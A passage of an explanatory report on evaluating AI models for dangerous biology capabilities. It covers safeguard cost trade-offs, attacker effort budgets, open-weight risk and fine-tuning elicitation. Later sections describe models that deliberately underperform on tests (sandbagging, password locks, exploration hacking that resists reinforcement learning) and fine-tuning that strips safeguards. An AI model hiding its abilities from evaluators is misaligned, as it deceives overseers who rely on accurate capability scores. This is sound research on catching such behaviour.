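Suppose the chance *p* that the model has crossed the threshold is 20%. A false alarm costs *F* = $2 million, mostly because safeguards block entomologists' legitimate questions about crickets, and a miss costs *M* = $50 million. The expected cost is 0.8 × $2 million = $1.6 million with safeguards and 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million without them, so the developer should add them. The two expected costs are equal when *p* = *F* / (*F* + *M*), which is about 4% here. The developer should therefore add safeguards unless it can get its estimate of *p* below about 4%, and "cannot rule out" can be defined as failing to do so.

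On the marginal-risk view, a miss adds only (1 − *s*) × *M*, where *s* is the share of the harm that would happen anyway because of the model already available. If *s* is 95%, the expected cost of releasing the new model without safeguards falls to $0.5 million, and the developer should leave them off. The break-even point is 84%, and below that the developer should use the safeguards even if only marginal risk matters.

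The two views can rest on the same test score, probability and arithmetic, and still differ because of *s*. A two-point lead for the older model doesn't prove that *s* is high, since the new model might be easier to use or respond better to retraining. It also matters whether the existing model is open or closed. Downloaded copies of an open model will still be around next year, but the owner of a closed model can tighten its safeguards, and then the new release would add more than it first appeared to.

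If the developer wants to publish the weights, a false alarm means giving up the whole release. Suppose that would cost $20 million. The expected cost of holding the model back is then $16 million, which is more than the $10 million expected from releasing it, so the developer should publish even if *s* is zero. Holding it back becomes the better choice if a miss would cost over $80 million, which is quite possible because nobody can withdraw published weights.

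Nobody has reliable figures for *M* or *F* in biology. A miss could contribute to a pandemic, so many people would put *M* at thousands of times *F* or more. If *M* is a thousand times *F*, the break-even chance is about 0.1%, and no test described so far could support a probability that low. A developer that followed this reasoning would put safeguards on nearly every capable model, so it is important to know the downsides of the safeguards themselves.

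### What false alarms cost

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, which gives some idea of these drawbacks. This wasn't a false alarm about capability, since Anthropic's assessments found significant uplift. But people with harmless questions would be affected in much the same way if a developer blocked as many questions on a model that was below the threshold.

When a classifier blocked a question, the system sent it to Opus 5, a less capable model. *Access versus catastrophe* (Constantin, 2026) reports that harmless requests set off the safeguards, that some sessions stopped mid-task, and that the blocking became a running joke. On August 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that, in its testing, a retrained classifier had cut switches to Opus 5 by about 85%. Anthropic was therefore later willing to let Fable answer most of the biology questions blocked at launch.

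The questions that remain blocked may matter more. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that Fable still hands requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and so isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Harmful and useful work can look very alike in these fields. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril by studying toxic components of snake venom. If a treatment arrives a year late because researchers had to use the weaker model, people will suffer, and nobody may ever trace the delay to a classifier.

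Anthropic accepted that its launch safeguards would frustrate biologists. It argues that blocking biology broadly allowed it to release Fable for everything else, and that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Users whose biology requests were blocked still got an answer from Opus 5 instead of a refusal. Safeguards needn't always be so broad. Those on Opus 4 covered a narrow range of weapons-related material, and Anthropic expected false positives to affect only a small part of its traffic.

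Developers can also give biologists separate access. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a biology model available only to qualified scientists, research institutes and government partners at trusted organisations. Anthropic's verification programme gives life science professionals looser safeguards on several of its models. This answers much of the objection, but OpenAI expects strong security and governance from the organisations it admits, so a doctoral student at a small university or a start-up with three employees may have trouble qualifying. Separate access also doesn't help with open-weight models, because a developer can't check who is using a downloaded copy.

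### How small steps add up

The main objection to the marginal-risk view is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Meta's report provides an example. Without gpt-oss, the best of its comparison models on the virology test was Llama 4 Maverick, at 27.3%. With gpt-oss included, it was 40.7%. A new model that scored 40% would have been almost 13 points ahead of the first figure, but it is no advance at all on the second. (Meta didn't include DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2, which OpenAI had compared with gpt-oss, so gpt-oss itself probably raised the real baseline by less than this.)

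Comparing a model with its predecessor causes the same problem inside a company. One of Anthropic's tests for Opus 4 asked about unusual ways of engineering harmless organisms, and nobody knew what score should count as a pass. Anthropic therefore compared Opus 4's score of 45% with Sonnet 3.7's 41%, a difference well within the margin of error. But it warned that such comparisons can have a "frog-boiling effect", in which gradual change hides the crossing of an important threshold, and it didn't treat the result as strong evidence that Opus 4 was below the company's upper threshold.

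Defenders of the marginal-risk view can reply that the baseline has already risen. People have downloaded gpt-oss, and Meta could not have undone that by withholding CWM, a weaker coding model. This is a good defence of releasing CWM, but it works less well as a rule for every developer, because developers' own past decisions set the baseline. The first company to release a dangerous open-weight model would be responsible for most of the added harm, and the second could point out that its own release had changed very little. Each company would then have a reason to let another go first, but no reason to stop the baseline from rising.

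One remedy is to fix the baseline at a particular year, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in their threshold definitions. Another is to set an absolute limit as well, which Wallace and colleagues recommend. But developers would still have to decide what to do when a model is close to that limit. In July 2025, OpenAI described the models before ChatGPT agent, which presumably included o3, as already on the cusp of High. It put High safeguards on ChatGPT agent, a closed model that was a little past the cusp. The next month it published the weights of gpt-oss, which after fine-tuning was about as capable as o3 or slightly less so, and therefore at the cusp or just below it.

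These decisions could be consistent if withholding gpt-oss would have had far greater downsides than putting classifiers on ChatGPT agent. But a mistake about gpt-oss would also have been more serious, because OpenAI couldn't undo it. Wallace and colleagues don't weigh these downsides against each other, and they leave the final judgement about risk to OpenAI's wider decision process.

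## How much attacker effort should count

Whether a developer can rule out a threshold depends partly on how much effort it assumes an attacker will make. A student with a laptop might have almost no chance of getting a model to the threshold, while a company with a research budget might do it in a month. The published rules differ widely on how much effort developers should assume.

How much attacker effort developers count matters most for abilities that a single easy step would bring out. If anybody could bring out an ability in an afternoon, calling it absent would be misleading. If it would take a hundred specialists several years, the ability would come more from the specialists than from the model. Developers have to set a limit somewhere in between. If it is too low, they may release a model that others can easily make dangerous, and if it is too high, they will treat even weak models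 as dangerous.

### Money, skill, data, time and access

The budget should not be stated only as a sum of money, because money pays for computing and much else but is a poor substitute for some of the other things an attacker needs.

One of these is skill, which includes choosing a method, running it and noticing when it has gone wrong. An ordinary company can hire skilled people, but someone planning an attack can't advertise the job, and anyone they approach might go to the police. Data can be hard to buy too. In their study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their datasets probably took more expertise than a novice would have.

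An evaluator usually has a few weeks, while an attacker may be able to wait a year for better tools. Spending more money won't always speed up a project. Access is often all or nothing, since money alone doesn't let an outsider retrain a closed model.

In the definition of the capability ceiling, a method's cost *c*(*m*) is therefore best treated as a list,

*c*(*m*) = (money, skill, data, time, access),

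and the method fits within a budget *B* only if it fits on every item. Converting the list into dollars and adding it up assumes that having plenty of one item can always make up for lacking another.

### A ledger for the cricket quiz

Suppose the cricket developer tests another model against its 65% threshold. The evaluators start with a refusal-free version, so the ledger leaves out what it would take to remove refusals. Each method adds to the one above it, and the numbers are invented.

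| Method | Money | Skill and data | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the questions plainly | $0 | None | 1 day | 55% |
| Add a search tool | $400 | Simple programming | 1 week | 61% |
| Train on published rulebooks | $8,000 | Experience of training models | 1 month | 67% |
| Train on retired umpires' answers | $90,000 | The same, plus umpires willing to help | 6 months | 76% |

Whether the model is over the threshold depends on who is trying.

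| Person | Money | Skill and data | Time | Best score | Reaches 65%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | $1,000 | Simple programming | 1 month | 61% | No |
| Wealthy beginner | $100,000 | Simple programming | 1 year | 61% | No |
| Engineer in a hurry | $10,000 | Can train models | 2 weeks | 61% | No |
| Patient engineer | $10,000 | Can train models | 3 months | 67% | Yes |
| Umpires' association | $100,000 | Can train models, knows umpires | 1 year | 76% | Yes |

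Both engineers have $10,000, so a policy that specified only a $10,000 budget wouldn't settle whether this model needs safeguards. The wealthy beginner has ten times the patient engineer's money but gets a lower score. A real cricket enthusiast with $100,000 would hire an engineer, but a would-be attacker might find that harder. The verdict also depends on the budget and the threshold together. If the developer had set the threshold at 60%, all five would have reached it, and at 75% only the umpires' association would have.

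### What the published rules assume

Among the published rules, the one in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss (Wallace et al.) describes the attacker most fully. Its example budget, "7 figures USD in GPU hours", could mean anything from $1 million to just under $10 million, and it covers only computing. The study mentions skill and data separately without quantifying them, and it sets no time limit.

METR asked OpenAI to clarify its assumptions about "low-resource actors", and OpenAI described a well-resourced one. Assuming a well-resourced actor is the more cautious choice when estimating the highest capability a model can be made to show.

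Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once set a figure as well. Version 1.0 (Anthropic, 2023) counted a dangerous ability as present if someone could bring it out for "less than 1% of the total training cost", using the best techniques the company knew of. The company assumed that an attacker could undo safety training, so a model's refusals did not affect its rating.

This directly defines a cheap step, but a percentage makes the budget grow with the model's training cost. The budget is $10,000 for a model that cost $1 million to train and $10 million for one that cost $1 billion. An attacker with $100,000 could do more to the first model than the policy counted, and far less to the second. The percentage is a fair way to judge how much of the final ability came from the original developer, but it doesn't describe any particular attacker.

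Anthropic dropped the 1% figure in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had found that specific methods can become outdated as research moves on. It replaced those methods with a general requirement to "match expected efforts of potential adversaries".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a little more specific. Anthropic had to show that its researchers couldn't get sufficiently useful results "when given enough resources to extrapolate to realistic attackers". The researchers had to assume that attackers might get around the safeguards or steal the weights, and had to do at least some basic fine-tuning themselves. The company also asked whether a model could reach a threshold without surprising advances in "widely accessible" techniques, meaning those a moderately resourced group could use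 without confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure. OpenAI assumes a better-equipped attacker, with strong infrastructure of their own.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, no longer has a criterion for elicitation. Its upper biology threshold describes a team with millions of dollars to spend on an entire weapons programme, but the policy doesn't specify how much of that the team might spend on improving the model. Anthropic promises more generally to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk.

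In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. Anthropic scored highest, at only 34%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. They argue that discretionary phrases such as "as appropriate" make it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments. "Realistic attackers" has the same weakness, because two evaluators could both believe they had matched such attackers after spending very different amounts. Anthropic's reasons for dropping the 1% are understandable, but it could have updated the figure instead.

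METR's guidelines avoid the need for a price by looking at why a model fails. METR (2024) wrote them mainly for tests of how well models act on their own, though the method could apply to other abilities. The aim is to measure what is likely to be accessible "with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement". Evaluators sort a model's failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that works on nearly every task. Examples include refusals, software bugs and answers in the wrong format.
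- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as when a model lacks specialist knowledge or misunderstands a technical concept.
- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for one task that might cause trouble on another. A model might check its work so carefully that it runs out of time, for example, but do worse elsewhere if it checked less.

Evaluators first work on a set of practice tasks, where they must deal with every spurious failure. If new causes of real failure keep appearing, they can stop after addressing the five most important ones. In the final test, they correct any remaining spurious failures or count those runs as successes, and they let the real failures stand. OpenAI often uses a refusal-adjusted score, which counts every refusal as a success.

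Under these rules, a model that refuses to discuss cricket gets credit for the laws of the game it already knows, but for other laws only if the evaluators manage to teach it them during the practice stage. This seems a sensible way to define a step that takes little effort, because an attacker who finds a general fix can use it on every question. But evaluators still have to judge which failures are spurious. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

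The European Union also leaves the amount of effort to judgement. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Evaluators must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" relevant to the scenario. They must also use at least state-of-the-art techniques, which may include fine-tuning, to avoid underestimating the model. The Code may therefore require more effort than a "realistic attacker" test would, because this requirement applies even when the likely attackers are amateurs.

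The Code says that evaluation teams need adequate budgets for computing and engineering, and that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Those days are for the evaluator, and the Code doesn't give a sum of money or say how long to assume an attacker would have. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that companies can comply with the Act in other ways, and that the Commission could start enforcing the rules on August 2, 2026.

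| Rule | Effort it assumes | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss study, 2025 | A skilled attacker with strong infrastructure and a large computing budget | Seven figures in US dollars, for computing |
| Anthropic's policy, version 1.0, 2023 | The best known techniques, up to a share of the training cost | Less than 1% |
| Anthropic's policy, version 2.2, 2025 | "Realistic attackers" | None |
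| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4, 2026 | Not stated for elicitation | Millions of dollars, for a whole weapons team |
| METR's guidelines, 2024 | "Plausible" enhancement | No money figure |
| EU Code of Practice | At least the relevant attackers' abilities and the state of the art | 20 business days, for the evaluator |

Published accounts of tests often don't show how much effort evaluators put in. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers had disclosed with the Code's elicitation duty. It lists no disclosures for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, although Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models that anyone can retrain. Anthropic reported using refusal-free versions in its weapons tests. OpenAI also had such versions but didn't specify which tests it used them in, and the comparison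 mentions only prompt wording for Google DeepMind's weapons tests. None of the entries mentions training a model to be better at biology. These developers may have done more than they published, but readers can't tell how much effort went into a given score.

### When one person's effort helps everyone

All these rules are based on what a single attacker could do, which makes sense if each attacker has to start from scratch. With open weights, people can share the work. If the umpires' association spends $90,000 on retraining and posts the result, the beginner with $1,000 can download a model that scores 76%.

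The users don't have to pay the association back, so even one download would give somebody the full benefit for almost nothing. Dividing the $90,000 among 900 users, at $100 each, would therefore overstate what each user spends. Let *B<sub>max</sub>* be the largest budget of anyone willing to publish their work. Anybody who can run the published version may be able to get as much from the model as someone with *B<sub>max</sub>* could, so *C*(*B<sub>max</sub>*) is the relevant ceiling even for a beginner.

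People already share altered models on a large scale. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. They also argue that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning too much trouble. A tamper-resistant safeguard raises *c*(*m*) but doesn't lower the score someone can reach with a large enough budget. If people share their altered models, the safeguard has to deter the most capable person who might publish one, which is much harder than deterring a typical attacker.

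The person who does the expensive work may also mean no harm, as in METR's example of the biology start-up that publishes its retrained model. Wallace and colleagues recognise that training a model for general science could give it dangerous abilities as a by-product, but OpenAI left the start-up's case out of scope.

An attacker's budget is a poor guide here because someone else is paying. A start-up can spend its investors' money, hire biologists openly and use data from its own laboratory. It would see this as ordinary product development, and it might have good reasons to publish, such as attracting customers or helping other researchers.

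It isn't obvious that the original developer should have to account for all of this. The start-up decides for itself whether to publish, and it could test its model first. If developers had to consider everything that any wealthy company might add, the budget would have no limit. The start-up might also have got just as far with a different open model, in which case the original release made little difference.

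On the other hand, the original developer can't take its weights back if the start-up tests badly or doesn't test at all. Casper and colleagues point out that open-weight models are often modified and redistributed many times in different countries, which makes it harder to decide who is responsible for any harm. As a reasonable compromise, developers could look at how companies have retrained earlier open models and include that amount of work in the budget, without having to plan for the most expensive project possible.

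### Safety margins for later improvements

Effort that is too expensive on the day of release may become affordable later. Suppose the cost of retraining on umpires' answers halves every year. If a method costs *c*<sub>0</sub> today, someone with a fixed budget *B* can afford it after

*t* = log<sub>2</sub>(*c*<sub>0</sub> / *B*) years.

For a $90,000 method and a $10,000 budget, that is a little over three years. The other items on the list may not get cheaper at the same rate. Umpires might remain just as hard to recruit, or a newer model might write answers as good as theirs and make them unnecessary.

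A developer can allow for this with a safety margin, acting while a model is still somewhat below the threshold. Stelling and colleagues recommend margins because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. It is hard to decide how large the margins should be.

Anthropic's 2023 policy set a safety margin in effective compute, which is roughly the amount of computing a model's training would have taken if training methods had never improved. The company aimed for its tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would cross the threshold, and it would repeat them whenever effective compute grew fourfold. A model just too weak to set off the warning at one test would be at about four-sixths of that amount by the next, so training could continue for a while as the evaluators worked. Anthropic also planned to test every three months, in case fine-tuning or tools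 had improved.

This proved hard in practice. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it hadn't explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold margin, and had relied on rough predictions there. Some of its tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It stopped requiring a sixfold margin because it didn't think the science of evaluations was mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. It also extended the three-month interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

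Version 2.2 still allowed some "headroom" in case someone stole the model in the months after testing or modified it through Anthropic's own fine-tuning products. Anthropic acknowledged that these effects were very difficult to estimate. Because it had no better measure of progress in elicitation, it used elapsed time, and treated six months of accumulated improvements as a reason to consider new testing.

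The EU Code requires a safety margin but doesn't set its size. The margin must be appropriate to the risk and allow for possible improvements after testing and for the chance that evaluators underestimated the model. The Code suggests considering how accurate similar assessments have been. METR's guidelines would help build that record. Under them, evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that their margin is large enough. Ideally, another team then tries to beat their score, and someone later compares the predicted performance with what people achieved.

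Suppose the cricket developer has kept a record like this, and the best scores for its last four models rose by 2, 3, 5 and 6 points in the year after testing. A margin of 6 points would have covered all of them, so the developer decides to add safeguards at 59% instead of 65%. The beginner's 61% is now enough to require them. Four models is a short record, and the margin covers only one year, but other people can check where the number came from and argue for a different one. But a larger margin will cause more false alarms.

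### Open weights, fine-tuning services and closed models

How the developer releases a model determines which methods outsiders can use, whether they can share the results, and how far ahead the developer has to look. For the model in the ledger, the release decision alone can change the verdict.

| Type of release | Methods available to outsiders | Highest score in the ledger | Reaches 65%? |
|---|---|---|---|
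| Closed, no fine-tuning | Questions and a search tool | 61% | No |
| Closed, with a fine-tuning service that accepts only published material | The same, plus training on rulebooks | 67% | Yes |
| Open weights | All four | 76% | Yes |

For a closed model that attackers can't fine-tune, money and skill matter less because attackers have fewer ways to use them. Evaluators should still assume that attackers are very patient. The margin only has to last until the next test, because the developer can retest the model and tighten its safeguards.

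A fine-tuning service can reduce the skill an attacker needs, because the developer runs the training. In the ledger, the wealthy beginner might be able to train on rulebooks without hiring an engineer. But the developer can also inspect the training material, refuse a customer and withdraw a retrained model, and customers who never receive the weights can't post them online. The budget should therefore depend on how well these checks work. Casper and colleagues note that several studies have shown ways to tamper with models through such services. Anthropic warned in version 2.2 that a model with dangerous abilities might be unable to pass its safeguard tests if untrusted users could fine-tune it without moderation, or if the weights were released.

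Models released with open weights should be tested with the largest budget and the longest time horizon. The developer has to consider the best-resourced people who might publish their work, including well-intentioned companies, and allow for methods becoming cheaper over several years. Casper and colleagues counted more than 3 million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b from one popular site. Because nobody can undo the release, a test that covers only what attackers can afford this year could be a poor basis for it, even if the result is accurate today.

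Someone who stole a closed model's weights could use every method in the ledger. They may also have more resources than an ordinary attacker, since a group that can steal well-protected weights probably has skilled people and money. But a thief might keep the weights secret, while an open release makes them available to everyone. How much the possibility of theft should count depends on the developer's security. If theft is a serious concern, the developer should use a budget closer to the umpires' association's than to the beginner's.

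## What fine-tuning reveals and what it can miss

Suppose evaluators use part of their effort budget for fine-tuning, and the model's score rises from 58% to 71%. The training may have uncovered an ability the model already had, or it may have added a new one. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes training that makes a model more likely to do what it could already do from training that expands what it can do.

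The capability ceiling includes both, as long as the training fits within the budget, so the 71% holds either way. But an evaluator who knows which one happened can say more about what an attacker with a smaller budget could achieve and how reassuring a low score would have been.

### Uncovering an ability or adding one

The type of training doesn't by itself show whether fine-tuning taught a model something new or drew out what it could already do. Training on correct examples can teach a model things it would never have produced without them, if the examples are good enough. Reinforcement learning can discover new behaviour, but if the developer keeps the model close to its starting point, it may only strengthen existing behaviour.

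*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains why it matters for safety whether an ability is hidden in a model or missing from it. People with few resources may be able to uncover a hidden ability with very little data and computing power. Adding a missing ability takes more information, and the amount is easier to predict. Yet a model with a hidden ability and a model that lacks it can get identical scores before fine-tuning.

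The researchers propose to measure how much a model absorbs from its training data. Imagine showing the model *n* training questions one at a time. If it gives the correct answer a probability of *p*, its surprise at that answer is log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits. The model then trains on the answer and moves on to the next question. The excess description length (EDL) is

EDL = (*b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b<sub>n</sub>*) − *n* × *L*,

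where *b<sub>i</sub>* is the model's surprise at answer *i*, and *L* is the finished model's average surprise on new questions of the same kind. Subtracting *n* × *L* leaves out the uncertainty that training never removed.

For example, suppose two models train on 100 cricket questions with four options each. Both start by guessing, so their surprise is 2 bits per question. Both finish at 0.2 bits, which means they give the right answer a probability of about 87%.

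- Model A knew the laws of cricket but wasn't using them. Its surprise drops to 0.2 bits after one example, so its EDL is 2 + 99 × 0.2 − 100 × 0.2 = 1.8 bits.
- Model B has to learn the laws. Its surprise falls steadily from 2 bits to 0.2 over the 100 questions, which adds up to 110 bits, so its EDL is 110 − 20 = 90 bits.

Models A and B have the same scores as each other both before and after fine-tuning, but B absorbed 50 times as much information. Anyone with one good example could have brought out A's ability.

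Some real models behave like A. According to *Bits That Count*, when a model already has an ability, a few bits of information in a single example can often unlock a large share of its best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Such limited training is very unlikely to have taught the model a new subject.

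Many cases probably fall between A and B. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) trained a model to match harmless medical terms to their catalogue codes. The model was faster to learn pairs it already partly knew.

### Training in stages

Evaluators can get a rougher answer by training the model in stages and testing it after each one. They usually start with a refusal-free model. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that such a model is convenient because developers can use it to evaluate many abilities, whereas fine-tuning for a capability targets one dangerous task.

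Here is how the comparison might look for the cricket quiz, with invented numbers. Each row includes the training from the rows above it.

| Version tested | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed | 58% | |
| Practice with the quiz format, using tennis questions | 61% | 3 points |
| Ten worked cricket answers | 68% | 7 points |
| A large library of cricket material | 71% | 3 points |

The tennis questions contain no cricket, so the first 3 points come from learning how to answer this kind of quiz. The next 7 points must come mostly from ability the model already had, since ten answers can't contain all the laws of the game. Only the last 3 points are likely to include much new knowledge. The developer should therefore expect people without a cricket library to get the model past the 65% threshold. If the ten answers had added nothing and the library had added 10 points, the final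 score would have been the same, but only somebody with the library could have reached it.

OpenAI's gpt-oss study had fewer stages but still attributed most of the gain in biology to removing refusals and adding a browser. A staged comparison is inexact because training on a large library can also uncover a capability that the ten examples didn't.

The same distinction applies when the score stays low. If the evaluators were trying to uncover a hidden ability, and their training usually works, a low score is good evidence that the ability isn't there. If they were trying to add an ability, a low score shows only that this team couldn't teach it with this material, and another team with better data might succeed.

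### Leaving hazardous text out of pretraining

A developer can filter hazardous text out of the pretraining data to try to leave no hazardous capability for fine-tuning to uncover. OpenAI halved the biology data for gpt-oss, which seems to have made little difference to that model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered their data more thoroughly and got a much larger effect.

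Researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, one on the full dataset and others on versions without documents related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. In the final phase of a milder version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

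The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on proxy questions about biological threats. On a version of the test that hid the alternative answers, they scored at about chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

The effect also survived much later training. The researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing subjects with about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text, over up to 10,000 small parameter updates. The filtered models resisted this training far longer than models with existing safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid the safeguards added to an unfiltered model for comparison.

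This retraining still took little effort. It ran for less than a day on very little hardware, while OpenAI assumed an attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anybody who can run 100 updates can run thousands more at little extra cost, but they expect good data to be harder to get. The documents they used for retraining and the accompanying tests had cost their creators more than $200,000, even though the material was a fairly harmless proxy. They add that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a collection affects what a model learns.

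Filtering did not stop the models from using information a user supplied. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet generate 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They asked the questions either alone or with a passage that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well when given the passage. A different kind of safeguard, added after pretraining, made models worse at using such passages. However, no combination of defences withstood every attack the researchers tried.

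One argument is that the model might give little uplift to somebody who can find the right passage, because that person could simply read it. This is convincing when the passage states the answer, but less convincing when the user can find the right papers and can't understand or combine them, because a capable model could help with that. Evaluators who test a filtered model should therefore give it a search tool and relevant documents, since testing its memory alone would make it look safer than it is.

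The models in this study were also far weaker than those that worry developers. They handled only text, had not been trained to follow instructions, and answered only short factual questions. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied whether filtering works better or worse as models grow. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed individual medical tokens rather than whole documents.

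Filtering became more effective as models got larger. An unfiltered model could match the largest filtered model on medical text with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents instead was less effective, since an unfiltered model then needed about 1/30 of the computing power to match the filtered one.

The 7,000 figure describes how hard it is to learn medicine from the filtered data. Restoring the knowledge afterwards was much easier, and further training on medical text brought the filtered models up to the unfiltered level. At the largest size, this took about 13 times as much text as restoring a model whose medical knowledge the researchers had tried to erase after pretraining. Rathi and Radford also mention the concern that models that learn efficiently might pick up a subject from the few examples a filter misses. The best current models are far larger than 1.8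 billion parameters, so the favourable trend may not hold at their size.

All of this evidence is about language models. For biological foundation models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, excluding data has not been a dependable barrier.

### Abilities that researchers hid on purpose

Evaluators usually don't know what hidden abilities a model has, so it is hard for them to check whether fine-tuning finds them. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) addressed this by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They trained models to do a task well when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the ability without the password, using the score with the password to measure how much there was to recover.

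Fine-tuning usually restored the hidden performance. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, one good example was often enough to restore most of it. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because one letter contains much less information than a full solution. Training on one locked subject often unlocked others, even when each had its own password.

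There were several exceptions:

- When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model improved but often stayed well short of its hidden ability, however many examples it saw.
- Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples, only a way to recognise good answers. But it worked poorly when the locked model almost never produced a good answer to reward, as happened in maths.
- Small models that had learned to hide an ability from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples as models that had learned to hide it later.

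The experiments measure only how well fine-tuning uncovers a hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues say the experiments may be a poor guide to what new abilities fine-tuning could add. A simple password lock may also be easier to undo than whatever might make a model hide an ability in practice.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with a new way of building models with hidden abilities. Fine-tuning again did best of the methods compared, according to the paper's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum.

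### Sandbagging

In the password experiments, the evaluators knew the model was hiding something, but with a real model they would have to find out whether it was. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can do this. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic, split into two teams. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. The other team had to work out which two.

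After 160 person-hours without training the models, the second team had classified only one of the five correctly. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three that were not sandbagging. After a further 80 hours with training allowed, it had classified two of the five correctly.

Training on one correct example of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But the same training sometimes raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score afterward didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This is a serious problem for detecting deception, but it matters less for estimating a capability ceiling, because the evaluator can use the higher score whatever caused the increase.

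Training restored the hidden performance only when it used tasks the models were sandbagging on. Training the models to stop refusing didn't restore it. Taylor and colleagues suggest that removing refusals could even cause sandbagging by accident, if the model stops refusing openly but still gives worse answers without saying so.

They recommend that, for now, developers train models on examples from the test itself to remove any sandbagging. They warn that password-locked models may be unusually easy to correct, and that their ten models and one team of investigators are too few to estimate how often the method would work. Reinforcement learning may be less dependable. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models that resisted it on biology proxy tests, though training on correct examples quickly recovered the models' ability. Evaluators who rely on reinforcement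 learning, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, would do well to train on correct examples too.

By 2026, undetected sandbagging had become a possibility outside specially built models. GPT-6 Astra could underperform when told to, and according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance.

The finding makes low biology scores less reassuring, but it doesn't cast doubt on high ones. A model can't fake knowledge of virology by trying less hard, so GPT-6 Astra's scores above the indicative thresholds for High still count. Its score on the open-ended protocol questions was 8.6 points below the threshold, even with every refusal counted as correct. The instruction to underperform had lowered the model's accuracy by about 16 points on another test. A hidden shortfall of that size on the protocol questions would have been enough to keep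 the model below a threshold it could otherwise have reached.

This wouldn't have changed the model's High rating, since OpenAI already treats it as High. The decision that it isn't Critical is more open to error because it rests on low scores. OpenAI says it used prompting and scaffolds where relevant, and lists fine-tuning among the methods that might bring out more ability. Developers normally consider fine-tuning a closed model only if outsiders might be able to retrain it. The sandbagging experiments suggest also using fine-tuning to check whether the model scored below its ability.

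### Scarce data, lucky scores and lost skills

Fine-tuning can give a wrong estimate of a model's ability even if the model isn't sandbagging. Training on correct examples is the best way to bring out hidden ability, but such examples are scarcest for the hardest tasks. The upper biology thresholds describe work that very few people can do. Someone would have to write correct answers to problems that may have no known solution, and some of those answers would themselves be dangerous. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who could demonstrate them. Evaluators could instead reward the model for good answers, but they would need to be able to recognise a good answer, and the model would already have to produce some.

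Training can also inflate a score, because a model that trains on material close to the test may learn how the test works instead of learning biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer would score 46% on the original version of their multiple-choice test, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

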